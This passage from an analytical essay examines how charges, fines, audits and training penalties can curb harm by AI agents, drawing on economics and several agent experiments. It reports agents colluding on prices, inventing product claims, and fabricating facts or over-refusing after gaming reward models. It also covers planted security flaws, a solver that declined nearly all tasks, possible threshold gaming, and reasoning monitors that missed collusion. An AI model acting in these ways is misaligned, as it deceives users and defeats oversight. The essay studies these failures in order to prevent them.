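The bill also has to keep rising as the agent does more harm. Suppose the agent has a wallet with 10 dollars for each hour, and the service answers requests first and collects the money afterwards. The charge for two and a half requests uses up the wallet, and every request after that costs the agent nothing. The agent sends six requests because it keeps 26 dollars after paying its 10, whereas four requests would leave it with 22. Net social value is 12, the same as with no charge.

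With a wallet of 16 dollars, the agent could pay the bill for four requests but would still send six, because six would net it $36 - 16 = 20$ dollars and four would net it only 16. Stopping at four becomes the better choice only when the wallet holds more than 20 dollars. The agent therefore needs enough money that sending six requests and losing all of it is worse than stopping at four, not just enough to pay for the right amount of harm.

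Lawyers call people judgment-proof if a court can order them to pay but nobody can collect. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people have too little reason to take care, because they pay nothing more once the harm exceeds the value of what they own. The agent with 10 dollars is in the same position.

If the agent must instead pay 4 dollars before each request, it can buy only two and a half requests with its 10 dollars, for a net social value of 13.75. That is too few requests, but it produces more net social value than six would.

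### When the owner holds the account

Many agents have no money of their own, so the operator bills the owner. The agent's sensitivity is then zero unless the owner passes the charge on, for example by giving the agent a budget or building the charge into its objective. If the agent ignores the bill and sends six requests, the owner gets data worth 36 dollars, pays 24 and keeps 12. If it sent four, the owner would keep 16. Making the agent count the charge gains the owner 4 dollars an hour, and society gains the same amount. The owner will leave the agent as it is if changing it would cost more than that.

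Charging the owner only works if the owner can pay and can control the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt both in *How to Count AIs*. Owners may be insolvent, abroad or hard to find. Even a careful and solvent owner can't predict or check every decision, because close supervision would cancel the benefit of having an agent. The paper compares charging only the owner to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee, who could most easily have prevented them.

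Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It would hold property and pay damages from its own assets, so a fine would leave the AI systems with less to work with. But courts would first have to work out which agent owes the money, and a corporation with few assets would have the same problem as the agent with 10 dollars in its wallet.

### Why money might matter to an AI agent

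Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that fines can deter AI agents. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their designers program them to maximise. Designers could make an agent value its own funds, but this would give it a reason to favour its balance over its owner's interests. Kolt also points out that much of the harm comes from incompetence. A charge won't help if an agent sends extra requests because it misread an error message.

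Arbel and colleagues argue that capable agents will respond to fines and other legal sanctions even without being trained on them. A sanction only has to interfere with the agent's goal, and the agent has to learn about it while working, even if the agent doesn't value money or respect the law. Since nearly every goal takes money or computing power, losing them should matter to nearly every agent. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation where readers can watch language models adapt as the expected payoffs change, but it doesn't measure how strongly agents respond in real work.

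Both arguments can be right, depending on the agent's budget. Suppose the owner tells the agent to collect as much useful data as it can, gives it an hourly budget and takes back whatever it doesn't spend. The agent pays 4 dollars before each request. It values money only for the requests it can buy, so its price sensitivity is the value of what one more dollar would buy, $(12 - 2q)/4$.

| Hourly budget in dollars | Requests an hour | Price sensitivity |
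|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 24 or more | 6 | 0 |

With a budget of 8 dollars, the agent is very sensitive to money, as Arbel and colleagues would expect. With 24 dollars or more, it is indifferent to small fines, the case that worries Kolt. With 16 dollars, it happens to send the right number of requests, but it would not adjust correctly if the harm changed. If the harm and the charge both fell to 2 dollars a request, an agent that counts each dollar as 1 would send five requests. The agent with the 16-dollar budget would send six, because it could afford every request it has a use for.

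### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to charge language-model agents for harm in simulated markets. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, but when the prompt warned them against undermining profitability, their prices averaged 0.57 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered the average to 0.24.

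Garra then removed the warning and subtracted a penalty from the profit figure that each agent saw. The penalty grew with how far and how long a firm's price had been above the competitive level. The index fell to 0.08, although Garra never told the agents about the penalty and found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed it. With only seven runs per condition, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The design also made the charge more likely to work, because Garra subtracted it from the same number that the prompt told the agents to maximise, and a charge to some other account might have had no effect.

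Fines did much less in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Two agents running on a small, 7-billion-parameter model played a similar pricing game, and a third copy of the model acted as a "warden" that could fine them. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, the agents' profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. With three agents and a warden, profits rose from 0.15 to 0.31.

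The researchers had told the warden to fine the firms as little as possible, and in the two-agent game the fines took about 4% of profits. Without the warden, each agent earned about 27.4 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so colluding earned it about 5.1 more a round. A fine of 4% would have cost it about 1.2. Even an agent that counted the full fine as a cost would have earned more by colluding and paying it.

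Garra's penalty also took only about 5% of profits in the last 50 rounds, but by then prices were close to the competitive level. The share of profit that an agent ends up paying is therefore a poor guide to whether a charge works, which depends on how much more the agent pays when it does more harm. Garra's penalty rose with the overcharge by a fixed formula, while the warden chose each fine itself.

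The small model may also have been too weak to respond sensibly. When it set prices with no competitor, it earned only 72% of the monopoly profit. When the researchers told two of these agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 and profits fell. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, followed the same instruction almost perfectly and priced at the competitive level. These results fit Kolt's point about competence, and they make the warden experiment weak evidence about how capable agents respond to fines.

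*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used much larger fines. Two firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by taking one good each. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban with no fines reduced it only to 44%.

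But the fined agents also read a notice every round about their status, the penalties and how to return to good standing, and the system could suspend them from the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test the notices without the fines, so their result shows that the combination works on these models, but not how much of the effect came from the fines.

How an agent learns about a charge can matter a great deal. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write product listings in an online marketplace. Under competitive pressure, the agents invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The researchers then lowered a merchant's reputation when the merchant drew more complaints than an honest seller would, and merchants with a lower reputation made fewer sales.

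This became an effective deterrent when merchants received a short note in each round where their score had dropped, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Merchants on every model tested then made far fewer false claims. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt did not lead them to correct themselves in the same way, and a comparison with placebo notes at matching times suggests that extra reflection alone was not the cause. The agents seem to have needed help to connect the lost sales with their false claims. An operator who charges for delay could similarly show the charge next to the requests that caused it, instead of sending one total at the end of the month.

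### When only some agents respond to a charge

A shared service will usually have some agents that count a charge and some that don't. In the base example, this mix does no extra damage because every request causes the same delay, so each agent that responds to the charge raises net social value by 4 an hour whatever the others do. This can change when agents choose between several servers or routes and the delay on each depends on how many others choose it.

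*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies networks with so many users that no single one noticeably affects traffic. If all users trade off time and money at the same known rate, a marginal-cost toll (a Pigouvian charge for the delay each user adds) produces the best possible traffic pattern on any network. If some users ignore the toll, traffic can be worse than with no toll.

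For example, suppose half of all agents count the toll and half ignore it, and there are three servers:

- Server A is open to everyone. The wait is proportional to its traffic, and is 10 minutes when half of all agents use it.
- Server B is open only to the agents that count the toll. The wait is always 19 minutes.
- Server C is open only to the agents that ignore the toll. The wait is always 10 minutes.

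Without a toll, the agents with access to B use A instead, the rest use C, and everyone waits 10 minutes. When half of all agents use A, the marginal-cost toll on it is worth another 10 minutes. For the agents that count the toll, the wait and toll at A now add up to 20 minutes, so they move to B, where the wait is 19 minutes. The agents that ignore the toll move from C to A until the wait there is 10 minutes again. Half the agents now wait 19 minutes and half wait 10, so the average rises from 10 minutes to 14.5.

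Brown worked out how bad this can get on series-parallel networks, which are networks built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side. If delay is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the amount of traffic, and a fraction $r$ of users ignore the toll, total delay can be up to

$$1 + p \cdot \min(r,\, 1-r)$$

times what it would be with no toll. The worst case is an even split. With linear delays the factor is then 1.5, and the example approaches it as the wait at B approaches 20 minutes. The factor grows with the steepness of the delay, which is a concern for computer services, where queues lengthen sharply as a server nears capacity.

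In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) found two conditions under which total delay on a series-parallel network never rises as more users start to count the delay they cause. All users must have access to the same routes, and every possible route through the network must be open. If some routes are closed, part of the network can reproduce Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey slower.

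The example with three servers doesn't meet the condition of equal access. If every agent could use every server, the agents that count the toll would move to C instead of B, and the average wait would stay at 10 minutes. If all the agents counted the toll, only a quarter would use A and the average would fall to 8.75 minutes. Before charging a mixed population, an operator should check whether the agents that respond have the same choice of servers as those that don't.

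### Penalties applied in training

A penalty built into the agent's objective raises a similar problem. A planner counts the penalty at every decision, but for most language-model agents the penalty applies only during training, when each harmful action lowers the model's score. There it works like a charge imposed by the training process. Once training ends, the penalty affects the model's behavior only through what the model has learned.

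Suppose designers train an agent on the shared service and subtract 4 from its score for every request in the log. The agent may learn to treat other people's delay as a cost, which is what the designers want. It may instead learn only to send about four requests an hour to this particular service. Both lead to the same behaviour in training and so to the same score, so training doesn't favour either. The agent may also find a way to send requests that the log doesn't record. Training would reinforce this because it scores higher than restraint.

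Arbel and colleagues compare the second possibility to a puppy that gets scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is fine. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report something similar in older versions of the company's Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits.

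Other kinds of training carried over better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents explaining how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. For the shared service, this suggests training the agent on many kinds of harm to others and the reasons for avoiding them, not only on a penalty for logged requests.

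Relying on this would be risky, though. Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Designers who apply a penalty in training therefore need to check the finished agent in situations the training did not cover.

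Reading the agent's reasoning is not a reliable way to check. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment in which researchers changed the small model's internal activations without further training. Pushing them in one direction lowered profits from 0.44 to 0.01 on the scale from competition to monopoly, and pushing them the other way raised profits to 0.78. Another copy of the model read the agents' reasoning and estimated how likely they were to be colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% whether the agents were competing or colluding.

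### Removing or doubling the charge

A more direct check is to change the charge and see what the agent does. Let $w$ be the cost per request that the agent counts even when nobody charges it, because of a penalty in its objective or something it learned in training. In the base example it sends

$$q = 6 - \frac{w + \kappa\tau}{2}$$

requests an hour when the charge is $\tau$ dollars a request. With the charge removed, the number of requests depends only on $w$. Comparing this with the number at the normal charge then gives $\kappa$.

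| Agent | No charge | Charge of 4 | Charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the charge in full, has no penalty | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Counts half the charge, has no penalty | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ignores the charge, has a working penalty of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Counts half the charge, has a penalty of 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ignores the charge, has no penalty | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Counts the charge in full, has a wallet of 10 dollars | 6 | 6 | 6 |

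Three of these agents send four requests at the normal charge, so testing them only at that charge would not distinguish them. Removing the charge does, because an agent restrained only by the charge returns to six requests, while one with a working penalty stays at four.

The last two agents behave identically at all three charges, but for different reasons, and they need different remedies. A smaller charge of 1 dollar a request distinguishes them, because the agent with the wallet can afford its whole bill and cuts back to 5.5 requests, while the agent that ignores money still sends six. So an agent with little money can respond to a small charge even if it ignores a large one.

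Yang and colleagues built a test of this kind into their marketplace. In one version, false claims never lowered a merchant's reputation, and the merchants kept inventing product features. Their honesty in the other version therefore depended on the penalty for lying. This may be good enough for a platform that can keep the penalty in place, but the same merchants would probably start lying again on a platform without one.

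An agent that keeps sending four requests after the charge is removed may be acting out of habit. To find out, the operator can change the task so that four is no longer the right number. Suppose the data become more valuable and $q$ requests are now worth $16q - q^2$. With no charge, an agent that counts the delay as a cost of 4 per request will send six, an agent with no penalty will send eight, and one with a fixed habit will still send four.

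An agent that learns from experience needs time to notice that the charge has changed. An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test, a problem that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raise about evaluations in general. The operator can reduce both problems by varying the charge at random between accounts during normal use and keeping each level in place long enough for the agents to adjust. The uncharged accounts will show how much restraint the agents have now, which may be less than they had before the charges began, because putting a price on harm can itself weaken restraint.

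## Setting the rate equal to marginal harm

In the base example, each request does 4 dollars of harm by making other users wait, no matter how many requests came before it. On a real service, delay grows faster than traffic because each new request joins a longer queue. Suppose instead that $q$ requests an hour do $q^2/2$ dollars of harm. The marginal harm is then $q$ dollars per request, and the average harm is $q/2$. The data are still worth $12q - q^2$ to the agent, so net social value is $12q - \tfrac{3}{2}q^2$, which is highest at $q = 4$.

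The operator now has several plausible rates to choose from:

| Rate per request | Basis for the rate | Requests an hour | Value to the agent | Harm to others | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No charge | 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | Average harm at four requests | 5 | 35 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | Average harm at six requests | 4.5 | 33.75 | 10.125 | 23.625 |
| 4 | Marginal harm at four requests | 4 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
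| 6 | Marginal harm at six requests | 3 | 27 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

Average harm per request is too low a rate because it includes the first few requests, which do little damage, while the agent is deciding whether to make the last one. The marginal harm at six requests, the number the agent makes today, is too high because the last request will do less harm once the agent cuts back.

An operator can often measure marginal harm only at the current level of traffic, so it may have to find the right rate in steps. If it charges 6 dollars per request, traffic falls to three requests, where marginal harm is 3 dollars. If it then charges 3 dollars, traffic rises to 4.5 requests, and repeating these steps brings the charge closer and closer to 4 dollars. The charge converges because marginal harm rises by 1 dollar with each extra request, which is less than the 2 dollars by which the marginal value of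 the data falls. With a steeper harm of $3q^2/2$, the operator would begin by charging 18 dollars, and the agent would stop making requests. The charge would then drop to zero, the agent would return to six requests, and the cycle would repeat. Moving the charge only halfway to the newly measured marginal harm each time would bring it to the right rate, which is 7.20 dollars.

### When the right rate keeps the agent out

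At the flat rate of 4, the agent pays 16 dollars for 8 dollars of harm. This can distort its decision whether to use the service at all, but not its choice between four requests and five.

Suppose the agent also has a set-up cost of 20 dollars an hour to rent a machine. At four requests it would lose 4 dollars ($32 - 16 - 20 = -4$), so it does not take part, even though taking part would add 4 dollars to social value ($32 - 8 - 20 = 4$). Under the flat rate, every agent of this kind with a set-up cost between 16 and 24 dollars stays out, although each would add to social value.

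The operator can avoid this by charging for total harm, so that $q$ requests cost $q^2/2$ dollars in total. Putting a penalty equal to total harm in the agent's objective has the same effect. Either way the agent maximises net social value, so it rents the machine and sends four requests. A cruder solution is to keep the rate at 4 and make the first two requests of each hour free, which also brings the bill for four requests to 8 dollars. But an agent that needs only two requests an hour would then pay nothing for the 2 dollars of harm it causes.

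A flat rate can also let in an agent that should stay out. Suppose each request does 4 dollars of harm, as in the original example, but connecting does another 20 dollars of harm because the service has to take a server away from other users. At 4 dollars a request, the agent pays 16 dollars for data worth 32. It takes part because it keeps the other 16, although it does 36 dollars of harm. The operator needs a connection fee of 20 dollars as well as the rate.

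The flat charge and the penalty for total harm also lead to different choices when the task changes. If the data become more valuable, so that $q$ requests are worth $16q - q^2$, the best level rises to $5\tfrac{1}{3}$ requests. An agent with the penalty chooses that level without any change to the penalty, while an agent that still pays a flat 4 dollars per request sends six. A bill that follows the harm curve would also lead the agent to the best level, and a flat penalty of 4 per request built into its objective would also lead it to send six.

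### Harm that depends on other agents

When several agents share the service, the harm of one agent's requests depends on how many the others send. Suppose two identical agents send $Q$ requests between them and do $Q^2/2$ dollars of harm to the other users. Net social value is now highest when each agent sends three requests. The marginal harm is then 6 dollars, so the right rate is 6 dollars per request. If the operator keeps the rate of 4 dollars that was right for one agent, each agent sends four requests and net social value is 32 dollars instead of 36. With ten such agents, the right rate is 10 dollars and each agent sends one request.

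A penalty also has to account for other agents' requests. A penalty of $q^2/2$ for an agent's own $q$ requests was correct when the agent had the service to itself, but if designers gave that penalty to both agents, each would send four requests. Dividing the total harm equally between them fails in the same way, because each agent's penalty then includes only half of the harm from its last request.

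The correct charge for each agent is the harm it adds while the other agent's requests stay fixed, as in a difference reward. At three requests each, this is $(6^2 - 3^2)/2 = 13.50$ dollars. The two charges total 27 dollars, although the total harm is 18, because each agent is charged as if the other's requests were already in the queue. Scaling the charges down to match the total harm would weaken the incentive to limit requests. The operator can read every agent's traffic from its own log, which the designers of a single agent usually can't do.

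### Choosing the weight on an impact penalty

A designer can set the rate equal to marginal harm only when the harm has a price. People can say roughly what an hour of waiting is worth to them, but a loss of 0.2 in average reachability, or a change in the agent's ability to pursue random goals, has no natural value in dollars or in units of task reward. The weight on an impact penalty has to convert these quantities into task reward, and designers usually choose it by trying several values and looking at the agent's behaviour. The agent does damage if the weight is too small and does nothing if it is too large, as Turner and colleagues found with weights above 1.

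Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, give a score $q_i(s,a)$ to each action the agent is considering. The penalty has the form of attainable utility preservation, with these scores in place of the agent's ability to reach auxiliary goals and a cautious action $a_0$ as the baseline:

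$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how good the action is. Afterwards someone reports the loss $\ell_t$, a number between 0 and 1 for how bad the outcome was, and the weight changes to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designers will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. The weight therefore stays level when the agent does harm once in every twenty actions.

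Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight so high that the agent always prefers the baseline action. The proof adds up the updates. Every unit of loss above the target pushes the weight up by $\eta$, so the total excess can only be as large as the weight's climb divided by $\eta$. The climb has a ceiling, because above $\bar\lambda$ the agent takes only the baseline action, does no harm, and the weight comes down again. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the weight starts at zero, the bound for a 5% target is 8.7% after 300 actions and about 5.4% after 3,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. But it does assume that a harmless baseline action is always available, that the overseers score every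 other action at least slightly differently from it, and that someone observes the loss.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real issues from open-source software projects. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly told the agent to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the baseline.

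| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target, but at the 5% target the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by using the baseline patch every time. This small gain may be partly because the penalty uses absolute differences, so it also penalizes patches that the overseers prefer to the baseline.

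The method did better in text adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, a 10% target cut violations from 21.5% of steps to 10.9% while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the same target cut them from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts the weight, with a fixed weight in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents harmed animals on about the same share of steps, the adjustable-weight agent earned more reward, 70 against 62. In a pair of short runs for each season, it harmed 61 animals in summer and 55 in winter, while the fixed-weight agent harmed 88 and 19, slightly fewer in total. The controller counted steps on which any animal was harmed, so a step that harmed one animal raised the weight as much as a step that harmed ten.

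The adjustable weight is therefore closer to a cap than to a Pigouvian charge. It adjusts until the agent meets the target, but someone still has to choose the target by comparing harm with benefit. Suppose such a controller holds the data-collecting agent to four requests an hour, and the value of the data then rises to $16q - q^2$. The controller would raise the charge to 8 dollars to keep traffic at four, and net social value would be 40. A charge left at 4 dollars would let traffic rise to six and give 42, which is closer to the best possible value of 42.67. If marginal harm rose faster with traffic than the marginal value of the data fell, the cap would do better than the fixed charge. A cap is also attractive when nobody can put a price on the harm, as with planted security flaws. But a limit on the average rate gives little protection against rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge.

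### Harm that is checked only sometimes

Measuring every request can cost more than the harm it prevents, so an operator may check only some of them. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968) treats breaking a rule as a gamble in which the offender compares the gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The fine should therefore equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a request does 4 dollars of harm and the operator catches one request in four, the fine should be 16 dollars, because $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 16 = 4$.

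When harm rises with traffic, the fine must also follow the marginal harm. An operator who checks one whole hour in four could charge four times the harm done in that hour, or $2q^2$ dollars. The agent's expected bill is then $q^2/2$ dollars an hour, and it sends four requests. In an hour that the operator checks, the agent pays 32 dollars, the full value of the data to it.

The rule depends on the true chance of detection. If the operator believes it catches one request in four but actually catches one in eight, a fine of 16 dollars works like a charge of 2 dollars per request, and the agent sends five requests. The agent also has to be able to pay the larger fine.

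On paper, a fine of 16 dollars one time in four and a fine of 200 dollars one time in fifty deter equally. Checks cost money and fines mostly do not, so the rule seems to favour checking rarely and fining heavily. But a risk-averse agent would respond differently to the two, and so may an agent that learns from experience, even if it has no attitude to risk. When the expected fine is $h$ and the chance of detection is $p$, the standard deviation of what the agent pays for one request is

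$$h\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{p} - 1}.$$

With $h = 4$, this is about 7 dollars when the operator checks one request in four and 28 dollars when it checks one in fifty. In the second case, more than a third of agents would still not have paid a fine after fifty requests. They would have no evidence that the requests cost anything, while agents fined unusually often might conclude that each request costs far more than 4 dollars.

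### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the prediction that equal expected fines deter equally. They used a common way of training language models, in which a second model called a reward model scores the answers and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. A reward model is an imperfect judge, so the trained model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Wang and colleagues compare the reward model to a regulator and the trained model to a firm. They call the part of the score that true quality doesn't support "rent":

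$$\rho = z_p - z_g.$$

Here $z_p$ is the reward model's score and $z_g$ is the true quality, estimated as the average score of two larger reward models.

Without audits, between 41% and 66% of the improvement in score was rent. True quality levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model. The kind of rent depended on what each reward model scored too highly. One gave high scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave high scores to answers that looked careful, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead.

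Agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion did not become more common. Neither reward model penalised it, but neither rewarded it. Rewarding a harmful behaviour therefore seems to do more damage in training than failing to penalise it, since the model actively learns what is rewarded. Better reward models also helped a lot. When Wang and colleagues picked the best-scoring of 64 answers instead of training, the share of the improvement that was rent fell from 42% with a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with one trained on 80,000.

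They then added audits. With probability $p$, an answer received its true quality score in place of the reward model's score, minus a fine:

$$z_g - F \cdot \max(0,\, \rho - \tau).$$

The tolerance $\tau$ exempted amounts of rent that were normal before training. The experiments kept $p \times F$ at 1 and varied $p$ and $F$, with three training runs for each combination. Two other AI models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers before this training.

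| Chance of an audit | Fine per unit of rent | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| True score every time | 0 | 75.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits cut rent's share of the improvement from 41% to 20%, but the answers were hardly better than with no audits.

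Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the variance of the training signal. Training compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The lowest result of this comparison was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with audits at 20% and −28.7 with audits at 2%. At 2%, a few fined answers therefore dominated the updates, and the model learned more from which answers happened to be audited than from how the answers differed.

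The three combinations were not perfectly matched, though. An audited answer lost its rent as well as incurring the fine, so the average loss per unit of rent above the tolerance was 1.02 at the 2% audit rate and 1.20 at the 20% rate. Frequent audits also gave the model more information about true quality. To separate the effect of this information from deterrence, Wang and colleagues ran 5% audits that replaced the score but charged no fine. The win rate was 68.0%, so the fine accounted for most of the improvement at this audit rate. They did not repeat this check at 20%, where the extra information would matter more.

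They also tried auditing suspicious answers, those that one reward model scored much higher than another did. This gave the best win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Random audits were about as effective per audit, and the share of answers audited stayed fixed.

A fixed audit threshold also gives the model an incentive to stay just below it. Tax economists look for clusters of taxpayers who report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins, and Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern here. They found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the model was learning to stay under the threshold.

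The experiments also tested a penalty on the wrong quantity, answer length. Models tended to write longer answers as training went on, and a common remedy is to penalise length directly. The penalty kept the answers short, but the win rate fell to 60.4%, lower than with no audits or penalty.

The trained models in these experiments had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the audits covered one pairing of model and reward model. The variance explanation applies to any agent that learns from individual fines, but it gives less reason to expect the same result from a capable agent that reads the schedule of fines in advance and calculates the expected fine.

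### Auditors with incentives of their own

Becker's rule takes the chance of detection as given. But if the auditor is an agent that decides when to look, that chance depends on the auditor's rewards and on how often it expects to find anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver, which does the task, and an auditor.

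Let $\Omega$ be what the solver gains by misbehaving, $F$ what it loses if an audit catches it, and $a$ the chance of an audit. The solver's deterrence margin is

$$aF - \Omega,$$

and it behaves well when this is positive. The auditor earns $B$ for catching misbehaviour, pays $c$ for each audit, and loses a further $f$ if it audits a solver that did nothing wrong. If the solver behaves well with probability $g$, the auditor gains from looking when

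$$(1-g)B - gf - c$$

is positive. If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would stop looking, and the solver could then misbehave safely. If the solver never behaved well, the auditor would always look. The only equilibrium is one where both sides mix, with

$$g = \frac{B - c}{B + f}, \qquad a = \frac{\Omega}{F}.$$

The penalty $F$ appears only in the second formula. Suppose a forbidden request is worth 4 dollars to the solver and the fine is 16 dollars, while the auditor earns 10 dollars for a catch, pays 2 dollars for each audit and loses nothing for a false alarm. The auditor then checks 25% of the time and the solver behaves well 80% of the time. Doubling the fine to 32 dollars lowers the auditing rate to 12.5% but leaves the rate of good behaviour at 80%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch, or halving the cost of an audit, would raise good behaviour to 90%.

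Game theorists have known this result for decades as the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but potential offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Learning agents may never settle at the equilibrium, since each side keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training instead of looking for one fixed set.

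They tried this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, based on how well earlier choices had worked. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. With two fixed sets of rewards they stayed at about 60%, and training the solver alone left them at 62.2%.

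On a separate set of programming problems, wrong programs made up 56.8% of responses, compared with 84.0% under the simpler of the two fixed reward schemes. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining more often, and it produced fewer correct programs than under that fixed scheme. But it declined selectively. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of all problems. Each result comes from a single training run.

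A side experiment showed that a small reward for declining can make an agent abandon a task almost entirely. A solver trained alone received a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining, so attempting a problem had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was above 10%. After training, it declined 97.5% of the time, although 60% of the programs it wrote were correct.

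The experiment did not vary the solver's penalty on its own, so it doesn't test the paradox directly. The closest evidence is a run with the controller's default rewards held fixed. Partway through that run, the auditor was letting 99.7% of programs pass. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common enough to make auditing unrewarding. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The default rewards also subtracted 2 from the auditor's score for an invalid test and added only 1 for catching a bug, so an auditor that often wrote invalid tests would have learned to let programs pass however many bugs there were.

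To keep an auditor working, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it lets pass. The auditor can then lose reward for missing an error, even if it flags nothing. They haven't tested this proposal. An operator who runs its own checks can more simply fix the audit rate in advance and choose requests with a random number generator. The chance of detection then stays at one in four however well the agents behave, so a fine of 16 dollars remains correct.

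## Finding the side effects the meter misses

Even a charge at the right rate applies only to harm that somebody measures. Suppose half of the harm in the base example falls on people who give up waiting and disconnect, but the service's log records only the waits of people who stay for an answer. The operator then charges 2 dollars a request instead of 4. The agent sends five requests an hour, and net social value is 15 instead of the possible 16.

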